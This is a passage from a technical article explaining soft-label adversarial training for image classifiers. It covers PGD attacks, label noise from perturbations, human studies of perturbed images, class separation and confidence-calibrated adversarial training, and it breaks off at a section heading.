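# Soft-label adversarial training: choosing probabilistic labels for perturbed examples near class boundaries

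## Adversarial training and the labels it uses

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier assigns an input, usually an image, to one class from a fixed list. In adversarial training, it learns from images that an algorithm has altered slightly to make it misclassify them. Each altered image normally keeps the label of the original. Soft-label adversarial training instead gives the altered image a probability for every class, say 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% deer, because the alteration may have moved the image towards another class.

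### Adversarial examples and how to make one

An adversarial example is an input altered within a fixed limit to make a classifier err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, gives the best-known case, in which a network classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after the addition of a pattern too faint to notice. One network tested in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images it was given, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

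A computer stores an image as a grid of pixel values, each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the image may be altered, most often by capping how far any single value may move (the ℓ∞ norm of the change). For small colour photographs the usual cap is 8/255, which is 8 steps on that scale, or about 3% of the range. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples for a classifier that correctly assigns image x to class c. A valid image z is an adversarial example at x if it lies within distance ε of x and the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than c.

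The standard way to look for such a z is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's prediction gets worse, and it needs access to the classifier's weights θ. The attack computes, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every value a small step α in the harmful direction and clips whatever has left the budget:

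x_new = clip( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_old, y)) )

Here y is the label and the sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient. The attack increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. If a pixel has a value of 120 and the budget is 8, any value from 112 to 128 is allowed. If the attack starts at a random 125 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, steps of size 2 lead to 127 and then 129, and the clip returns the value to 128. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of size 2 in training on small photographs, and twenty in their hardest test.

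### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues also wrote down the objective that most later work starts from:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the alteration δ that raises the loss most within the budget. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. In practice the two alternate: for each batch of images, the algorithm runs PGD, then updates the weights as though the altered images were the training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neural networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. Nine years later, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues,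 2026) opens with the same formula.

The loss compares the prediction for x + δ with y, the label that somebody gave to x, but nobody has checked that y also fits x + δ. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) say that common practice is to copy the clean input's label to its adversarial counterpart, and they argue that the copied label is often wrong. The argument for copying is that researchers choose a perturbation budget ε small enough to preserve the true label. According to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust models, the true label "should stay the same" everywhere within the customary budgets.

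### What a soft target does to training

A classifier produces one raw score zₖ (a "logit") for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a target distribution q it is

L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

With a hard label, q is 1 for the labelled class y and 0 elsewhere, so the sum reduces to −log p_y. A soft label contributes a term for every class to which it assigns nonzero probability.

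The gradient takes two lines. Since log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and since the entries of q add up to 1, the loss equals −Σₖ qₖzₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating with respect to one score zᵢ gives −qᵢ from the first term and exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ, from the second. So

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ

Training moves each class's score against its gradient, raising the score when the predicted probability is below the target and lowering it when the probability is above. The size of the gradient equals the gap between the predicted probability and the target.

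Suppose a model must assign an altered photograph of a cat to one of three classes. The table compares a hard label with the soft label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at three stages of training. A negative entry means that training raises the score for that class.

| Raw scores (cat, dog, deer) | Prediction p | p − q, hard label | p − q, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.667, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.367, 0.133, 0.233 |
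| 1.95, 0.69, 0 | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | −0.300, 0.200, 0.100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | −0.064, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.236, −0.153, −0.083 |

At the start, training on either label raises the cat score. In the second row, the prediction matches the soft label, so training on that label no longer changes the scores, while training on the hard label still raises the cat score. In the third row, the soft label lowers the cat score and the hard label continues to raise it. The hard label would do so even at scores of 8, 1 and 0, where the cat probability is already 0.999, because the hard-label loss reaches zero only when the gap between the scores is infinite. A real network cannot set the scores of one image freely, because the same weights serve every image, but each example still pushes the weights toward these changes.

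The attack also depends on these differences. Croce and Hein point out that the gradient with respect to the pixels, which PGD follows, contains the factors p_y − 1 and pᵢ, so it nearly vanishes when the classifier is very confident. The attack may then fail because it has no useful direction to follow, which is one form of gradient masking.

### Entropy, divergence, temperature and teachers

The entropy of a distribution, H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ, measures how spread out the distribution is. A hard label has entropy 0, the soft label in the table has about 0.80, and an even split over three classes has the maximum, about 1.10.

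Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a prediction p is from a target q: KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ). It is zero only when the two agree. Cross-entropy equals H(q) + KL(q‖p), where H(q) is the entropy of the target, so for a fixed target the two losses have the same gradient, and papers use them more or less interchangeably. With a soft label, cross-entropy cannot fall below H(q), which is 0.80 in the cat example.

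Label smoothing is the simplest soft label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced it for ordinary training in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), on the reasoning that a network which learns to put full probability on every training label becomes too confident and may generalise badly. In the form given by *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (2020), with K classes and a smoothing strength s,

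q = (1 − s) · (hard label) + s/K for every class

With ten classes and s = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. The rule doesn't depend on the image's content, so an image labelled "cat" gets the same probability for "truck" as for "dog".

Temperature is a number T that divides the raw scores before the softmax. A higher T softens the probabilities, so the scores 4, 1 and 0 give 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 at T = 1, but 0.543, 0.257 and 0.200 at T = 4. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used temperature to transfer what a large network, the teacher, had learned to a small one, the student, which they trained on the teacher's softened probabilities. They argued that the probabilities given to wrong answers carry information. A model is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that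 than to mistake it for a carrot. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors, a small one trained on hard labels made 146, and a small one also trained to match the large network's outputs at T = 20 made 74.

Adversarial distillation applies this to adversarial training, with a separate robust teacher supplying the soft labels. The loss is often a weighted sum of two terms, one for the hard label and one for the teacher. As *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes, at T = 1 this sum equals cross-entropy with a single soft target that mixes the two, and label smoothing is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that gives every class equal probability for every input. Many methods that look different therefore amount to different choices of q.

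TRADES, a widely used method introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), used a soft target before soft labels received much attention. It applies the hard label only to the clean image. For the perturbed image, it adds a second term that penalises any difference between the network's prediction there and its prediction on the clean image.

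### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a trained classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. Ideally, an image would count towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labelled it correctly under every alteration within the budget, but computing this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. An attack can miss alterations that cause errors, so the reported figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

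The common test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to need no tuning. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and one that uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. They run in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous attack. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation.

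Most of the experiments use three image sets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size in 100 classes. Tiny-ImageNet has images 64 pixels square in 200 classes. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up, training 18-layer networks on all three with ε = 8/255 and running AutoAttack on the full test sets.

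Making a classifier more robust lowers its clean accuracy, and the methods usually have a parameter that controls this trade-off. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the second term of TRADES from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a harder test, but the best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy. The 38 robust models Bunzel lists for CIFAR-100 average 66.6% clean and 32.1% robust accuracy, so there is still much room for improvement on datasets with many similar classes.

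### Robust overfitting

Researchers came to suspect the labels used in adversarial training mainly because of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Longer training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it hurts a great deal in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and dropped to 48.6% by the end of training. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. TRADES also suffers from robust overfitting, and smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove it. The most dependable remedy they found was early stopping, which means keeping the network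 from its best epoch as judged on held-out images.

Later work suggests that memorising hard images contributes to the fall in test robustness. Lee and colleagues tracked the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images and found that test robustness began to fall just as the network began to fit them. Dropping hard images from the later part of training raised test accuracy, and by more in adversarial than in ordinary training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that shuffled the labels of the images the network could not learn robustly. The network still fitted nearly all of these images, and robust test accuracy fell along the same curve as with the correct labels, so what the network learns from them late in training has little to do with their content.

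The gradient p − q suggests that a softer target might help because it no longer pushes the network towards full confidence on images that don't justify it. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that hard labels also make the network rely less, late in training, on features that classes share, although these features are useful on new images. For example, wheels help to tell an automobile from a frog, but they also raise the truck score, and under a hard label any probability on "truck" counts as error. Both explanations favour soft labels, but neither establishes which kind to use.

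Replacing the label that a perturbed image inherits from the original involves several choices. The first is whether the image needs a different label at all, since an attack moves some images much closer to another class than others. If it does, the original class must still keep some of the probability, and the next choice is how much. The rest can be divided evenly among the other classes or weighted towards those the image has come to resemble. These probabilities can come from a fixed formula, the predictions of the network in training, or a separate teacher. Choosing a teacher is difficult because a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student, as Lee and Chung (2025) found in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. Testing the trained network then requires attacks strong enough to distinguish a real gain in robustness from a failure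 of the attack.

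## Deciding whether a perturbed example needs a different label

Suppose a classifier has to sort numbers into two equally common classes. Numbers in the first class follow a normal distribution centred on +1, numbers in the second class follow one centred on −1, and both distributions have variance 1. The two bell curves overlap, so a number near zero could have come from either. At any point x, the probability of the first class is the height of its curve divided by the combined height of the two. The heights are proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2) and exp(−(x + 1)²/2), whose ratio is exp(2x), so

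P(first class | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

This formula gives the true label distribution, the exact probability of each class given the input. Nobody knows this distribution for photographs. When an attack pushes an example of the first class from x = 1 towards the other class, the example keeps its inherited label, the one copied from the original.

| Position x | True probability of the first class | Probability under the inherited label |
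|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.40 | 1 |

An example pushed to 0.5 is still more likely to belong to the first class, though by a smaller margin. At −0.2, the inherited label is wrong more often than right. The effect of a push also depends on where the example starts. A push of 0.5 lowers the probability of the first class by 0.15 for an example that starts at 1, but by only 0.004 for one that starts at 3. The inherited label is most misleading for examples that end up near the boundary, where another class becomes equally likely.

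The same is true of photographs only if their classes also overlap and a perturbation as small as 8/255 covers a significant part of the distance between classes, and researchers disagree about both conditions.

### The label-noise argument

Dong and colleagues argue that labels inherited from clean examples amount to label noise. They treat a label as a random draw from the true label distribution and define label noise as the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. They assume annotators make no mistakes on clean images, so any noise in the perturbed set comes from the perturbation.

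The argument begins with the attack, which tries to lower the probability of the labelled class y. Suppose the attacker can use an ideal classifier whose outputs are the true probabilities. Then lowering the output also lowers the true probability, and the true label distribution shifts. The proof measures the shift by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Between (0.88, 0.12) and (0.73, 0.27), for example, it is 0.15. If f(x) is the true probability of class y at the clean image x, the shift is at least

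(ε/2) · (1 − f(x)) · σ_m/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M

Here L limits how fast f can change as the image changes, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of f within the perturbation budget.

The assigned label, meanwhile, stays the same. The whole shift therefore becomes a mismatch between the assigned and the true distribution. Such a mismatch forces a minimum amount of noise: if two distributions differ by 0.15, draws from them must disagree at least 15% of the time, however one pairs the draws. Averaging over N training images gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

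label noise ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · σ_m/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M − √( log(2/δ) / (2N) )

The last term allows for sampling error and is only about 0.006 for 50,000 images and δ = 0.05. The quantity q is the average true probability of the labelled class on the clean images, which Dong and colleagues call data quality. For small ε the bound grows with the perturbation budget, and it falls as data quality rises. If the true distribution assigns probability 1 to the labelled class of every clean image, q is 1, the first term vanishes and the bound drops below zero, so it gives no information. The theorem can therefore show label noise only when the clean images were already somewhat ambiguous.

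The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The curvature σ_m has to be positive in every direction of the input space, which has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image. If the probability fails to curve along even one direction, σ_m is zero and the bound is vacuous. The proof also uses an input at which the labelled class has a probability of exactly 1, and the two bell curves above contain no such point. For attacks on a real network, Dong and colleagues prove a second bound, which subtracts the network's error in estimating the true probabilities. They concede that these estimates may be poor without careful regularisation. So the theorem gives conditions under which noise must arise, but it doesn't measure the amount in CIFAR-10.

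The step about copied labels leaves out a further complication. An attack moves each example away from its own label, so two identical inputs with different labels end up in different places. In the bell-curve case, a push of 0.5 moves the centre of the first class to 0.5 and the centre of the second to −0.5. Of the examples that land on 0.5, 62% carry the first label, while the true probability there is 73%, so together the copied labels understate the first class. They overstate it only for a network that fits each example separately, which is roughly what an overfitted network does.

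Dong and colleagues also give an example in which many identical images are all certainly cats, and a perturbation shifts the true distribution for each to 90% cat and 10% other classes. Labels drawn from the new distribution would differ from "cat" 10% of the time, so training with every image labeled "cat" is like training with 10% wrong labels. This noise is milder than the figure suggests, because "cat" remains the best single guess for every image. The example also assumes the shift rather than deriving it from the theorem, whose bound is vacuous for the clean images because they have q = 1.

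### Overfitting on a fixed set of perturbed images

If inherited labels are noisy, they should cause overfitting even without the rest of adversarial training. To test this, Dong and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, perturbed them once with ten-step PGD against a network that was already robust, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this fixed set with standard training for 1,000 epochs. The network overfitted markedly with a perturbation budget of 16/255, but not when trained on the same images without perturbations. Since the training images never changed, an attack that keeps adapting to the network cannot have caused the overfitting.

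They repeated the test with random Gaussian noise instead of the attack, raising the noise to as much as 80/255 to bring the test error close to that of the adversarial case. The network did not overfit, which suggests that overfitting needs more than a distorted training set.

But nobody asked people to label either set of images, so it is an assumption that PGD shifts the true label distribution and random noise does not. Noise of 80/255 surely makes some tiny photographs harder to recognise. The overfitting was also clear only at relatively large budgets, and 16/255 is twice the usual budget.

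Label noise would also explain other observations. Robust overfitting grew with the perturbation budget used in training. It shrank when Dong and colleagues trained only on the images that a group of robust networks classified most confidently. When they trained a fairly large network for much longer than usual, its robust test error rose and then, after about 1,000 epochs, began to fall again. In ordinary training, researchers had reported this second fall mainly on data with many wrong labels. Memorisation of hard images is a rival explanation, though, and selecting images by confidence removes hard images as well as ambiguous ones.

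### Perturbations that change what people see

A more direct test is to show altered images to people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. These reverse the usual case, because the class that people see changes while the classifier's answer stays the same.

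The researchers used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each image, an algorithm searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the original towards it as far as the perturbation limit allowed. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With a limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm succeeded on 21% of images, and one of the researchers, editing pixels by hand, succeeded on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

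One network in the study came with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any alteration of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered by that much, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The guarantee was correct, but the alterations it covered included some that turned images into other digits.

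These budgets are large. A budget of 0.3 is about 76/255, more than nine times the usual limit for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues also designed their images to change the true class, whereas a training attack is designed only to raise the loss. Their study shows that perturbations within a common MNIST budget can change the true class, but not that PGD finds such perturbations.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record at the time, under the standard AutoAttack with the customary perturbation limit of 8/255. They collected the 2,629 altered test images that still fooled it. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, each labelled every image and rated their confidence. An image counted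 as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the images that fooled the network and 7% of the whole test set.

In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog to these images. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

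The study is small, and its three viewers were colleagues rather than a random sample. They also mislabelled some of the clean versions, so some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack, although the viewers' average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images. They looked only at images that had fooled the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have no trouble with the other 7,371.

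Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that adversarial images fool people more easily if the attacked network is robust. The problem is therefore relevant to adversarial training, where the attacked network becomes more robust as training goes on. However, training attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, and the paper shows only one example for them, a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after ten steps of PGD, so we can't tell how often this happens.

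*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) splits the training loss into two parts, one for altered images whose true class is still y and one for images whose true class has changed. The second part trains the network on wrong labels. The method keeps the label and corrects the image, using a second network that learns a mask to weaken the perturbation pixel by pixel and try to keep the original class. On handwritten digits, the mask kept most of the changes to the background and reduced the changes to the digit itself.

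On CIFAR-10, one version of the method raised clean accuracy from 83.0% to 85.1% and accuracy under 100-step PGD from 51.9% to 54.1%. Under another strong attack, based on the difference between the scores of the right class and the best wrong one, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. These results are consistent with the idea that perturbations that change an image's class harm training, but they don't establish it, because the mask weakens perturbations in general, which by itself tends to raise clean accuracy. In the main experiments, nobody checked whether the images the mask corrected had really changed class to a human eye.

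### The distance between classes

There is a simple way to ask whether a perturbation could carry an image into another class, which is to measure how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, did this for four image sets. For each training image they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the same distance that defines the perturbation budget. The table gives the smallest such distance in each set, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. (On this scale, 8/255 is 0.031.)

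| Image set | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

Yang and colleagues compare the distance between images of different classes with 2ε, because two images can turn into the same perturbed image only if they lie within 2ε of each other. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair from different classes is more than three times that far apart. With ε = 0.031, a perturbed training image stays within 0.031 of its original and at least 0.181 from every training image of another class, which is nearly six times as far. Test images are no closer to the other classes. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the comparison excludes a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

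The paper proves this as a theorem. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest image. An image of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer does not change. The classifier therefore makes no errors on clean images or on images perturbed by less than r.

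In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) tested a practical version, the 1-nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the nearest training image. On 135 two-class problems drawn from CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of clothing images, this classifier had higher average robust accuracy than TRADES over a range of attacks.

If the classes are separated in this way, the inherited label has a true probability of 1 everywhere within the budget, even at the edge, so a soft label would add error. Soft labels might still help a network to train, but by regularising it rather than by correcting a wrong label.

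However, the measurements cover only the images in the data sets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not settle the matter for the full distribution from which those images came. The distance also measures only the largest difference at any single pixel value, and two photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere, even if both show the same cat. A large distance between photographs of cats and dogs is therefore weak evidence of how far one must alter a photograph of a cat before people see something else. The altered images lie between the photographs, where the data set has no examples.

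MNIST shows that this gap matters in practice. Its classes are at least 0.737 apart, more than twice the perturbation budget of 0.3, so it passes the separation test. Yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit that people saw in 21% to 26% of their attempts at that budget. They explain that standard data sets are tidier than real-world data. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and even an unlimited sample of them might never include the altered images. A classifier can therefore label every MNIST image correctly, keep each label unchanged within the budget, and still disagree with people about some of the altered images.

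The disagreement is partly about what "true label" means. Yang and colleagues show that classifiers can be both robust and accurate on the images in these datasets, but this cannot establish how people would label a perturbed image. Human studies have tested that, but they find that the perceived class changes only in a minority of cases. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right about the images they did not show to anyone, people would still assign the original class to 93% of test images perturbed at 8/255.

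### Shifts that leave the top class in place

Someone who favors soft labels can accept that figure. In the bell-curve example, moving the input from 1 to 0.5 lowered the first class's probability from 0.88 to 0.73, so the soft label needed to change even though the first class remained the most likely.

This reply is sound, but how much it matters depends on how much the classes overlap. If the two centres are moved to +3 and −3, the formula becomes 1/(1 + exp(−6x)), and a push from 3 to 2.5 lowers the probability by less than one in a million. If classes of photographs overlap as little as this, the hard label remains right for practical purposes on nearly every example. The reply therefore needs evidence that small perturbations change people's judgement by degrees.

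The best evidence comes from Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, with different perturbations of between 2/255 and 16/255, and asked which looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither a cat nor anything similar. One version had a perturbation that shifted the predictions of a group of neural networks towards "cat". The other had the mirror image of that perturbation, which was equally strong but no longer matched the picture. People could look for as long as they liked. Across almost 400 participants, they chose the version perturbed towards "cat" 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the effect grew with the size of the perturbation. When the photograph did show the class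 in question, and the versions differed in how strongly the networks predicted it, the effect was 3 to 5 points.

Perturbations of the size used in adversarial training therefore affect human perception, and in the same direction as they affect the networks. However, these results come from comparing two pictures, so they do not give class probabilities. A person can be certain that both versions show a clock and still find one slightly more cat-like, so a preference of 5 points does not mean that the label should be 5% "cat".

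Veerabadran and colleagues also ran a test in which people had to name the class, which comes closer to what a soft label needs. After a brief glimpse of an image, participants made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with an adversarial perturbation than with the same perturbation flipped upside down. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. But these perturbations measured 32/255, four times the usual budget, and the researchers note that the perturbations may simply have covered up parts of the image that people rely on.

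*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that agreement varied widely between participants and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. The experiments tested whether people give an image the same label as a network does, so the result doesn't contradict a small bias between two versions of one photograph. But it suggests that a network's probabilities are a poor guide to what people see in an image made to fool it.

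The closest thing to a measurement of ambiguity at the usual perturbation budget comes from the invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. After the attack, about 440 of the 10,000 test images showed no clear object, and a label that spreads its probability across classes describes such images better than a hard label does. Roughly 280 others looked like a different class to most viewers. For those, the original hard label would be wrong, and so would a mildly softened one, because it still gives most of its probability to the original class.

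The case for a new label is therefore good for a minority of images at 8/255, and better at larger budgets or against more robust networks. Whether the remaining images need new labels is still an open question, because none of these studies asked a large number of people to classify the same training-time adversarial image. The spread of their answers would directly estimate the true label distribution. Without that estimate, a training method has to infer from the network or the data which images have moved towards another class, and by how much.

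## Setting how much probability the original class keeps

Nobody has measured how people's judgements divide over perturbed training images, so a training method needs a rule for how much probability the original class keeps. The simplest rule keeps the same share for every perturbed image. Others lower the share when the perturbation is larger or when the original image is harder to learn. None of these rules requires a separate teacher model, and the versions below all divide the remaining probability evenly among the other classes.

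### The same share for every image

Label smoothing with a fixed strength is the usual baseline. It takes one line of code and almost no computation. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, chose it over training a second model to supply the labels.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, tested smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. They tried smoothing strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and kept the best. Smoothing raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 47.6% to 52.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 86.7%.

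Lee and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They smoothed the labels only in the last 20 of 110 epochs and gave the original class a probability of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points under PGD but by only 0.2 under Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a stronger test similar to AutoAttack. Smoothing for fewer epochs may explain part of the difference between the studies. But Qin and colleagues tested with PGD alone, so their gain might also shrink under a stronger attack.

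### A share that falls with the size of the perturbation

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) makes the label less certain as the perturbation grows. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, designed it for classifiers that may decline to classify an input. Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to be highly confident right up to the edge of the perturbation budget, and they suspected that a network cannot extend this behaviour sensibly to larger or different perturbations. An even spread of probability over the classes should be easier to extend, because a network can keep predicting it for anything further away.

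The method changes the attack as well as the label. Ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the true class. If the classifier rejects uncertain inputs, however, an attacker needs a confident mistake, so the attack in CCAT maximises the probability of the most likely wrong class:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x + δ)

Suppose one altered photograph of a cat gets a probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes, and another gets 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". The ordinary attack selects the first because its cat probability is lower, although almost any confidence threshold would reject it. The CCAT attack selects the second because the "dog" prediction is more confident.

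The label for the resulting image mixes the hard label with an even distribution over all K classes:

q = λ(δ) · (hard label) + (1 − λ(δ))/K for every class

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and ρ controls how quickly the hard label's weight falls as the perturbation grows. The table gives the original class's total probability when there are ten classes. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10 in their main experiments.

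| Size of the perturbation | Share at ρ = 1 | Share at ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ε/10 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| ε/4 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| ε/2 | 0.55 | 0.101 |
| ε | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At ε/10, λ is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and the even part adds 0.065, so the original class keeps about 0.41. With a budget of 8/255, changing pixel values by one brightness level already cuts the original class's probability to 0.34. These labels are a way to train the network to be unsure about altered images. They are not estimates of the true label distribution, because no person would become that unsure about a cat after so small a change.

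An example perturbed by the full budget gets a label that assigns every class equal probability, which carries no information about the true class. Half of each training batch therefore consists of clean images with hard labels. At test time, the classifier rejects any input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that at least 99% of correctly classified clean images pass. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the threshold was about 0.6.

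### The two-point proposition

Stutz and colleagues also prove that CCAT can avoid a kind of error that hard labels cause. Suppose two points, 0 and ε, belong to different classes, and 80% of the data lies at 0. An attack can move either point onto the other.

Under ordinary adversarial training, the attack always chooses the point where the network gives the example's class a lower probability. Any difference between the predictions at the two points therefore raises the loss, so the best network gives the more common class a probability of 80% at both points. It misclassifies all the clean data at ε, which is 20% of the total. Training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples gives the same result.

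Under CCAT, an example that the attack has moved the full distance gets a label split evenly between the two classes. At 0, the training data is 80% clean examples of the more common class and 20% moved examples, so the best prediction gives the more common class 80% + 10% = 90%. At ε, the data is 20% clean examples of the rarer class and 80% moved examples, so the best prediction gives the rarer class 20% + 40% = 60%. Both predictions pick the right class, so the clean error is zero.

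In general, if a proportion p of the data lies at 0, CCAT reaches zero error when

λ(ε) < min( p/(1 − p), (1 − p)/p )

For p = 0.8 the limit is 0.25. The CCAT rule always satisfies the condition, because λ(ε) = 0.

The result covers only clean accuracy. An attack that moves an example from ε to 0 produces an input identical to a clean one, so no threshold can reject the attack and accept the clean input. The setting also assumes that some clean examples of different classes lie within ε of each other. Yang and colleagues found no such pair among the CIFAR-10 training images. The proposition therefore shows what CCAT can do in principle but doesn't explain its results on photographs.

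### How well rejection works

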